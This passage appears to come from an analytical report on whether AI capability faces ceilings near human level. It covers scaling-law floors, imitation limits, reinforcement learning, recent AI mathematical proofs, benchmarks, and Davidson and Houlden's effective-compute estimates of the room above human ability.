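Merrill and colleagues' transformer fit can be used to estimate how large the difference in floors would have to be. In that fit, the transformer's loss is 1.92 above its floor at 10¹⁸ operations and 1.13 above it at 10²⁰, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.115. Now suppose another architecture has the same exponent and coefficient, but its floor is 0.06 lower. When it matches the transformer's loss, it is still 1.98 or 1.19 above its own floor. The compute it saves is

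(1.98 / 1.92)^(1/0.115) ≈ 1.31 at 10¹⁸ operations, and

(1.19 / 1.13)^(1/0.115) ≈ 1.57 at 10²⁰.

Chen and colleagues found almost exactly this advantage, 1.30 and 1.55, for models that grow by copying layers. The match shows that it is hard to distinguish a lower floor from a larger exponent with experiments of this size. It doesn't show that growing models have a lower floor, because the two studies used different text. The difference would be clearer in much larger experiments. At 10²⁵ operations, the lower floor would save a factor of nearly five, while Chen and colleagues project 2.7.

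### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models all share the same exponents, and that architecture and data change only the coefficients. They derive the exponents from three mechanisms:

1. As a model's predictions become more confident, the signal that drives its learning fades. The loss from incomplete training therefore falls as the cube root of training time.
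2. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. This part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to the network's width.
3. Most layers make similar corrections, and their errors partly average out. This part falls in inverse proportion to depth.

Doubling both width and depth gives a transformer about eight times as many parameters and halves the loss from the last two mechanisms. The loss due to limited size therefore falls as *N*^(−1/3), where *N* is the number of parameters. If developers divide extra compute evenly between size and data, the loss above the floor falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

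Liu and Gore show that these exponents fit three model families reasonably well when they exclude models with too little training. Merrill and Gundlach and their colleagues measured considerably smaller exponents. Liu and Gore's framework could be consistent with these results, because they expect their exponents only in large, well-trained models. But all three families are transformers, so Liu and Gore's tests provide little evidence that other architectures scale the same way.

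Liu and Gore also predict that looped transformers will keep the same exponents as long as the three mechanisms still apply. Chen and colleagues' changes, which are meant to make each layer do more useful work, may alter the third mechanism by letting layers build on one another's results instead of making similar corrections. In one experiment that supports this explanation, the boundary operator's advantage stopped growing when Chen and colleagues made the networks wider but not deeper.

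Even if exponents can change, the evidence so far doesn't show that architectures level off at different heights. Gundlach and colleagues, like Liu and Gore, treat the floor as a property of the text, which would make it the same for every architecture.

### Randomness in the text

Part of E, the floor on loss, measures unpredictability in the text and isn't a limit on intelligence. Any predictor, including a person, would have some loss on the word after "My neighbour's cat is called", because no amount of training would make the name reliably predictable without other information about the cat.

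The rest of E, if there is any, would come from patterns in the text that the architecture can never learn. Only this part would be a ceiling on the architecture. Experiments measure E as a whole, and nobody knows how much of a large collection of text is truly unpredictable. If a transformer and a hybrid have the same E, both may learn every pattern in the text in the limit, or both may permanently miss the same amount.

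Estimates of the sum also vary. Gundlach and colleagues list published values from 1.68 to 2.01 for broadly similar web text. Two teams got 1.69 and 1.8 from the same experimental results, so differences between fitting methods can be larger than the differences between architectures that researchers are trying to detect.

A small difference in E could also matter a lot. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on difficult reasoning, such as the answer at the end of a long calculation. If an architecture can never do this reasoning, and its loss on each of those tokens is five points higher, its average loss rises by only 0.005. When Merrill and colleagues used their formula to predict the loss of a 32-billion-parameter transformer, the error was about 0.03, six times that increase. An architecture could therefore have a permanent weakness in an important ability without any visible effect on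 its scaling curve.

### Equal loss, unequal skills

Tay and colleagues found large differences in ability between models with the same loss. After initial training, they trained each model further on tests of language understanding. The table compares three models that had reached a loss of 1.61. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language tasks, and SQuAD tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage.

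| Model | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer (738 million parameters) | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer (2.9 billion) | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer (2.9 billion) | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a simpler way of combining information when it reads the input. As researchers made it larger, its loss improved from 2.15 to 1.61, but its GLUE score fell from 65.4 to 57.3. Someone who looked only at the loss would have thought the model was steadily becoming more capable.

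Merrill and colleagues found smaller differences between their seven-billion-parameter hybrid and transformer. After the main stage of training, the hybrid scored higher than the transformer in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but lower in general question answering (66.8 to 68.5). After further training, the hybrid scored higher in question answering too.

Loss predicts task performance better when the models are similar. Bansal and colleagues found that loss had an almost linear relationship with a standard measure of translation quality. Chen and colleagues predicted that their 7.4-billion-parameter model would score 0.384 on the set of language tests, and it scored 0.387. Scaling laws can give good forecasts for a familiar type of model, but they are less reliable for comparing very different architectures, which is what a comparison of ceilings requires. They are even harder to apply to brains,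 because researchers can't systematically vary the size of a person's brain and the amount of text it learns from.

### How far away is the plateau?

Researchers could settle the question by training models until their losses stopped falling, but this would take far too much compute. In Merrill and colleagues' fit with free exponents, a transformer trained with 10²³ operations has a loss 0.50 above its floor. To get within 0.05 of the floor, it would need about 460 million times as much compute, or nearly 5 × 10³¹ operations. That is more than four million times the 10²⁵ operations that Chen and colleagues give for a modern training run. Better architectures and data would reduce the compute needed, but every current estimate of E depends on a long extrapolation.

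Plateaus do appear in practice when data are limited. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. As they made standard models larger without adjusting other settings, the loss eventually rose because the models were fitting accidental details of the training text. Models that looped through their layers more times reached a lower loss before it rose.

Part of this difference came from the training settings. A stronger penalty on large parameter values reduced the standard models' problem, but a looped model still matched their best loss with 2.2 times less compute. Looping adds no parameters, which seems to have made the looped models less likely to memorise accidental details. With so little text, these architectures had different resource-bound ceilings, even if they would all reach the same minimum loss with unlimited data.

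## Does learning from human data cap AI at the human level?

A language model that reached the irreducible loss would predict human writing as well as possible, but it might still be no more capable than the people who wrote it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the reason for this worry. A generative model learns to reproduce the probabilities in its training data, so we might not expect it to outdo the people who produced that data.

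Suppose 30% of the people who answer a question online get it right. A model trained on their answers has the lowest loss when it gives the right answer a probability of 30%. If it picks answers according to its probabilities, it will also be right 30% of the time. Asking it to answer like an expert could raise this to the experts' rate, but no further. This argument assumes that imitation succeeds, unlike the claim that learning a human-like mind is intractable.

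Text can be harder to predict than to write, which the argument overlooks. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The author only had to choose the primes and multiply them. To predict the factors, a model that has read the product must factor it, and factoring a 600-digit product is far beyond any person. Predicting human text perfectly would therefore require abilities that the writers lacked, though training may never produce them.

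A model can also outdo the people it learned from in more practical ways, by averaging out their individual mistakes, combining skills that no one person has all of, or practising on tasks where a computer can check the result.

### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer to play chess from game transcripts, and it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can produce this effect and confirmed it in experiments.

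If a model gives move *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* it plays that move with a probability proportional to

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*).

At a temperature of 1, the model imitates the players, including their mistakes. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. The table shows how often it would play the best move in two invented positions. In the first, 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among three mistakes. In the second, 30% find it, 50% make the same tempting mistake and 20% play something else.

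| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 11% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering a model's temperature works like taking a vote among the people it learned from. The vote is better than a typical player when people make different mistakes, but worse when most of them make the same one. It also can't produce a move that nobody in the data would consider. Voting can therefore lift a model above the people it learned from, but probably not very far above them.

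### Combining skills

Suppose several skills are unrelated, and one person in a thousand has each. About eight people in the world would have any given three of them, and probably nobody would have a given four. A model that learns from everyone's writing could acquire them all. It might still fail to combine them, because few texts show how to do that.

A recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, may be an example of this. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (reported in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Few mathematicians, if any, have mastered all of that. Alpöge says Claude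 supplied parts of the argument outside Alpöge's expertise.

### Practice with a checker

Reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples of success. When AlphaZero played chess against itself, the rules of the game determined who had won. A language model starts by learning from human writing, but developers can then train it on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to write text like those that pass the check.

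This method needs a reliable checker, and the model has to succeed occasionally, because it learns little from a problem if every attempt fails. Researchers disagree about whether the method teaches models anything new.

### New abilities or better reliability?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It used a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

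1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original, or *base*, models solved more problems when given many attempts. For example, a base model might solve problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training might then raise A to 90% but make the model stop trying the approach that sometimes solved B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average of A and B | Trained model, average of A and B |
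|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |

The paper also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning the trained models used. It concluded that the trained models' abilities are "bounded by the base model". By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a model on the output of a more capable one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

However, success after very many attempts is weak evidence of ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of hitting it within 1,000 attempts. A language model also gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof that fits in its output. "Bounded by the base model" therefore needs a stated limit on the number of attempts.

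Better reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would need about 10²⁰ attempts to find the proof, or roughly three million years at a million attempts per second. If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, 12% of attempts will succeed, and at 99% per step, 82% will. Training can therefore make the proof practical to find even if it adds no step that the base model couldn't already produce.

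The order of the training problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities its base model lacks if the training follows a curriculum. A curriculum usually starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and moves on to harder ones as it improves. A model that would never find the 20-step proof by chance could start with proofs of one or two steps.

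The dispute isn't fully settled, but the 2025 result seems to reflect particular training methods more than a general limit on reinforcement learning.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Famous unsolved problems test the imitation argument more directly, because there is no human solution to copy. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture states, roughly, that waves can focus very strongly only for short periods. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

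OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October. By the next day there was also a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The key to the proof was a newly constructed differential equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a related problem in geometry, in every dimension. People had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

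Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later, after several independent programs had checked it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines by 25 November.

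Human understanding has lagged behind. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements but doesn't prove them outright.

The AI's share of this work varies. Torres, citing a comparison in *Quanta Magazine*, reports that Alpöge repeatedly gave the AI expert guidance over months, while most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and an AI can do together, while OpenAI's results are better evidence of what AI can do with little help.

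Human data doesn't cap AI at the human level in mathematics. A failure can be a poor guide to what a model will do a few months later. In August 2026, Anthropic described an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a related result.

However, mathematics is a nearly ideal subject for practice because a computer can check a proof almost without error. These results are much weaker evidence about work that nobody can check quickly.

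### Mistakes on easy questions

The same generation of models still gets some very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, each an original and three close variants. The researchers kept a question only if at least one earlier model had got it wrong, and a group only if at least three out of four people had answered its original correctly. The test therefore shows models' weak spots, not their performance on everyday questions.

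The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on all four attempts at each. On this stricter measure, the top five averaged 86%. If their errors were independent, models with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The top five did better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions.

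Extra attempts hardly helped the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and 97.9% at least once in four. It nearly always missed the same questions. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, improved from 69% to 84% with four attempts, so many of its mistakes were on questions it could sometimes answer correctly.

People working without calculators or other tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the top models' scores on the full set. Nobody tested whether people could give 16 correct answers in a row.

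People and models found different tasks hard. On a larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). The models showed the opposite pattern on the final set, with 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical tasks. AI's abilities look uneven partly because we compare them with people's, which would look just as uneven if AI were the standard.

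Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. Longer reasoning doesn't help much if a model has misread the picture. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical tasks but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

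Newer versions of the same model did much better, though. The table shows scores on the stricter measure.

| Model | Mathematical and rule-following tasks | Reasoning and language | Position and space | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | 82% | 33% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83% | 83% | 74% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

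Each category has only 18 to 51 groups of questions, so the margins of error are wide. The vision scores of the two GPT models could overlap, but the improvement from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is probably too large to be due to chance.

About 8% of the wrong answers look like a side effect of imitation. In these cases, the model either gave the textbook answer to a famous puzzle although the question had changed an important detail, or accepted a false premise. But imitation doesn't explain why models miscount mugs, since people count well and a good imitator should too. More likely, models have few examples to learn from because people rarely write down what is obvious from a picture.

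### Judging research ideas

Researchers often have to choose between ideas long before anyone can know which will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement on proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and rated one at least two points higher than the other. Models had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

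The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Scores from other researchers matched the preferred choice 77% of the time. The models' scores have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Unlike in vision, the newer models in this test weren't clearly better.

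Part of the gap comes from how models interpret the task. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and the models often focused on how well it did so, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared a question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

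The test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time on proposals for the same question, barely more than chance. So a judge who perfectly predicted which projects would succeed might still score badly.

Models do better on questions that experiments can settle. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight AI research problems with measurable goals. A model or a human expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best expert attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

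This contrast fits the idea that checkable results are the main way for AI to get past the human level. But *TasteVal* also gives models quick feedback after each experiment, so they don't have to judge an idea entirely in advance.

Two other tests suggest that judging ideas in advance remains difficult for models. *rTaste* (2026) asked models to propose inexpensive experiments based on new papers and found them worse at choosing among their own proposals than at producing them. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The proposals covered the topics researchers studied in 2026, but rarely the specific approaches they took. Judging proposals by their similarity to human work would be unfair to a model with better ideas than people, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that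 resembled no human paper.

### Lasting ceilings or gaps in training?

If a weakness comes from training, it should shrink when developers add relevant examples or feedback without changing the architecture. The rapid progress in vision fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the test results don't show whether the companies changed the training, the architecture or both between versions.

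If the architecture sets a ceiling, the weakness should persist across model sizes, datasets and training methods, and disappear when researchers train a different architecture on the same data. The experiments in which hybrids tracked swaps that transformers couldn't follow were of this type. Nobody seems to have done a similar comparison for the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Different models often fail on the same questions. In one group of four related questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong but rarely missed the other three. This suggests a common cause, which could be training data or basic design, since the models probably share much of both. Researchers could describe the picture in words and ask the question again. If the models then answered correctly, the problem would be in how they take in images, not how they reason. Researchers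 could also train models on millions of computer-generated pictures with known answers. If counting errors persisted at every scale, an architectural limit would become more likely.

Research judgement is harder to test because a project can take months or years to succeed or fail. Researchers could train models on the outcomes of thousands of finished projects, then have the models and experts predict the outcomes of new ones. If the models improved steadily, that would mean they had mainly lacked feedback. If they stopped improving well below the experts, despite more data and larger networks, that would be evidence of a ceiling on this kind of mind. If models and experts levelled off at the same accuracy, the outcomes might be impossible to predict any better, and that limit would apply to every kind of mind.

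## How much room is there above human ability?

None of the theorems or test results so far establishes a firm ceiling on AI near the human level. The ceiling could be only slightly higher or enormously higher. Capability has no natural unit that extends beyond the human range, so researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, have estimated the distance from human ability to the ceiling in *effective compute*. This is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

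### Effective compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. For example, if a new method needs 10²⁴ operations to train a model that used to take 10²⁵, it cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. A developer who still uses 10²⁵ operations can now train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ with the old method.

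Software running on a fixed amount of computing power can't improve forever. No program will make a pocket calculator think as well as a top scientist. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) call the point where improvement stops the "effective limits" of software, which this report calls a resource-bound ceiling. To simulate AI systems improving their own software, they needed to know how far away that ceiling is.

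Their estimate starts from the first AI that could do all of an AI company's research. They compare that AI with the human brain, then compare the brain with the best possible learner.

### From the first AI researcher to the brain

Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, based on a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations per second for 30 years. They assume that the first AI to automate AI research will take 10²⁸ operations to train, and that once trained it will do as much useful thinking per operation as a human expert. The AI would therefore use 10,000 times as much compute to learn as a person does, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Because both figures are very uncertain, they widen the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

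This part of the estimate has the best support, because brains show that such efficient learning is physically possible. But the 10²⁴ operations don't include evolution, which supplied much of the brain's inductive bias. Developers might have to use a lot of compute to find equally good biases before an AI could learn as efficiently as a child.

### Seven possible gains over the brain

Davidson and Houlden then list reasons to think the brain is far from the best possible learner, and guess how much room for improvement each one implies.

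| Possible gain | Why the brain falls short | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| More data | People don't live long enough to make full use of so many synapses | 10–100,000 |
| More relevant data | Even an expert spends at most about a third of the day on focused study of the subject | 3–10 |
| Better data | Most teaching is far from ideal, and nobody can learn from examples of superhuman work | 3–300 |
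| Fewer physical constraints | Signals travel slowly, and each synapse learns only from what happens nearby | 3–100 |
| The best of human variation | No one person has all the gene variants that help people think | 3–10 |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome limits how complicated the brain's learning rules can be | 3–30 |
| Better coordination | People have to share ideas through language, which is slow and imprecise | 3–10 |

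Physical constraints are the clearest difference between kinds of mind. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position in a text, whereas a brain needs separate synapses in each place. Gradient descent can also adjust every parameter based on an error in the final answer, while a synapse has only local information. But computer hardware has its own constraints, such as the time it takes to fetch numbers from memory, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and software evolved together. Davidson and Houlden allow for both points when they guess at this multiplier.

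Multiplying the seven lowest values gives 10 × 3⁶, or about 7,300, roughly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the seven highest gives 9 × 10¹³, about 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden suspect some of the gains overlap, so they reduce the upper figure to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16.

### Is the brain short of data?

The largest multiplier comes from a scaling law. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study suggested training a network on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses. If each counts as a parameter, the brain should learn from 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data. At one piece per second, that would take about 63 million years, and a brain gets only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years.

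A smaller network with more data could therefore reach the same prediction error using much less compute. Davidson and Houlden report that the researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated a saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30,000.

The answer depends heavily on which scaling law one uses. With the values that Merrill and colleagues fitted to their transformer, a network with 3.7 billion parameters and 18 billion tokens would match the brain's predicted loss. That network is 27,000 times smaller than the brain but uses 18 times as much data, so training it would take only about 1,500 times less computation. Both results also assume that brains follow a formula fitted to language models and that people take in one piece of data per second. The eyes alone deliver far more raw information. Davidson and Houlden accept that the best balance of size and data for a brain might be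 completely different, which is why their multiplier starts as low as ten.

### Starting from 10²⁶ operations

The figure of 10²⁸ operations was a guess about a future system. Six months earlier, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) had assumed 10²⁹ for a model of the GPT-6 generation. That assumption and slightly higher multipliers gave a total of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude for software.

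Recent training runs have been much smaller. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these include models that set new performance records, and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

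The table shows how the total changes if the first AI to automate AI research takes less compute to train. The range for the gap extends two orders of magnitude either way, as in Davidson and Houlden, and the total is the gap plus their 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for gains over the brain.

| Operations to train the AI | Gap to the brain (orders of magnitude) | Range for the gap | Total room for better software |
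|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 4 | 2–6 | 6–16 |
| 10²⁷ | 3 | 1–5 | 5–15 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 | 0.5–4.5 | 4.5–14.5 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 0–4 | 4–14 |

The last row may be an overstatement, because no Claude model yet automates all of AI research, and the first to do so may need a larger training run. Kaplan's figure also covers most of the models, but not all. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the strongest models may have used more operations, possibly 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0.

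A smaller training run leaves less room for better software because developers have already made some of the possible improvements. But the ceiling is no closer for a company with a given stock of chips. Suppose a company can afford a run of 10²⁸ operations, and its first research-automating AI needs only 10²⁶. The company has lost two orders of magnitude of possible software gains, but it can make up for this by training the next model with 100 times as much compute. Ignoring the uncertainty about the first gap, the total room for improvement is 8 to 14 orders of magnitude in either case.

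### The energy cost of an operation

Better chips would raise the ceiling further. Davidson and colleagues measure chips by how many operations they can do with one joule of energy, and they take the upper limit from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

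1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

One joule is therefore enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Ordinary chips erase information all the time. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them, or 16 bits, and puts out one, so it loses eight bits. Davidson and colleagues allow a little more for intermediate steps and assume ten erasures per operation. The rest is division:

1. The limit is 3 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
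2. Today's chips manage about 10¹³.
3. The ratio is 3 × 10⁶, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Current chip technology can reach only a small part of this. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that it could improve about 200-fold, a little over two orders of magnitude. Going further would take new kinds of hardware. *Reversible* computers, which keep enough information to run every step backwards, erase almost nothing and so could in principle exceed the limit.

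The Landauer limit also applies to brains. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ operations from each joule, about five times as many as a current chip. That is still about 600,000 times less efficient than the limit allows. Neither kind of mind is close to the physical limit, but engineers can replace chips with better ones and can't do the same with a person's neurons.

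Developers can also make more chips. In early 2025, AI used perhaps 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this share could grow 100-fold, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000, or a little more than five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add another nine.

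| Source of effective compute | Estimated room (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | about 6 |
| More chips, using energy on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | about 9 more |

The first three rows add up to about 24 orders of magnitude. Using Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 for software, instead of 13, gives a total of 17 to 27. These figures ignore cost, regulation and people's willingness to cover large areas with solar panels, so they are a poor guide to what anyone will build. They do show that the physical limits on AI hardware are far above its current level. The software estimate is much less well supported than the Landauer limit because it isn't based on a physical law.

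### Guesses and double counting

In an online exchange with Davidson, one reader asked why the software multiplier for a better learning algorithm should be 3 to 30, and not 300 or three million. Known physical limits barely constrain the number. The reader found no evidence in the paper about where the limits lie, and worried that its equations and simulations would make the forecast look better supported than it is.

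Davidson agreed that the figure for a better learning algorithm is especially weak, since it stands in for every improvement that nobody has thought of yet. The numbers are guesses by people with relevant expertise, which others then reviewed, and Davidson conceded that the paper probably understates the uncertainty. But Davidson maintained that the paper does contain evidence. Readers can check its reasoning about the brain's shortage of data, the share of the day people spend studying and the variation between people. The interviews also turned up several large improvements over the brain, when they might have turned up none.

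After the exchange, Davidson and Houlden added a warning that some gains, including those from removing physical constraints, could plausibly exceed their upper estimates. They also give a reason to doubt such large totals: the biggest gain in training efficiency they cite is about 100-fold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2, and Epoch AI found no examples of much bigger gains over any period.

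The reader and Davidson are both partly right. The list gives good reasons to think that the brain falls well short of the best possible learner, but very little reason to put the limit at ten orders of magnitude above the brain rather than five or 20. An upper limit needs an argument that nothing better is possible, and the paper gives no such argument for any of the seven multipliers.

Overlap between the gains is easier to handle. A well-designed course, for example, is both more relevant and better organised than everyday experience, so the same improvement might be counted under both relevance and data quality. Gifted people may also learn faster because their brains have a better learning algorithm. If relevance is entirely part of data quality, and human variation entirely part of the learning algorithm, five multipliers remain. Their lowest values multiply to 810 and their highest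 to 9 × 10¹¹, or about 3 to 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden allowed for overlap only at the top of their range, but it would lower the bottom too.

### From efficiency to capability

Even with a reliable estimate of effective compute, we wouldn't know how much more capable an AI could become. By ten orders of magnitude above the brain, Davidson and Houlden mean that 10²⁴ operations could produce a mind as capable as one that would take 10³⁴ operations with learning as efficient as the brain's. They don't claim that someone could train a human-level mind with 10²⁴ / 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴ operations, which a phone doing a trillion operations per second would finish in under two minutes.

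Nobody has built such a mind, so any description of it is an extrapolation. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of what a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow. That increase is the bottom of their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Greenblatt estimates that it might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast. The gap between each copy and the top human experts could also be about three times the gap between those experts and a typical expert. This is another rough guess, but it suggests that even the bottom of the range leaves room for AI systems well beyond any person.

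Returns could shrink along the way. If the scaling curve of Merrill and colleagues' transformer continued, six more orders of magnitude would cut its loss above the floor to about a fifth, and 16 would cut it to about a seventieth, so most of the improvement in loss would come early. Brute-force planning gives similarly poor returns, but small gains in loss or search depth can still matter a great deal.

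Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capability as much as it has in recent years. They say this is arguably too optimistic, because developers may have to spend much of their compute on producing good training data. It could also be too pessimistic if someone finds an architecture that scales better.

Events in 2026 show that efficiency and capability can be only loosely connected. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models that the company tested on its own unpublished code. Since early 2026, the models' loss after the first stage of training has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital reports that improvement on measures of capability has not sped up as much, and that researchers disagree about why.

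Capability can also rise while the loss barely changes. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure. Davidson and Houlden count such improvements as software, but they estimate the distance to the limit from training efficiency alone, so their estimate could miss some of the remaining room for improvement.

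## What do ceilings imply for the speed of an AI takeoff?

Even if the ceiling on AI is many orders of magnitude above the human level, it could affect the speed of a takeoff long before any system reached it. This could happen in three ways:

- Improvements could get harder to find as software approaches the ceiling, so that acceleration ends early.
- One kind of system could stall at its own ceiling until someone invented another kind.
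- AI could keep getting cleverer but gain little extra power over the problems that matter, because those problems are so hard.

### How a distant ceiling slows progress

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI progress from the point when an AI company first automates all its research. It assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, all as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips after that, so further progress comes only from software. Better software increases the amount of AI research, which improves the software again. If this loop keeps speeding up, it produces a software intelligence explosion.

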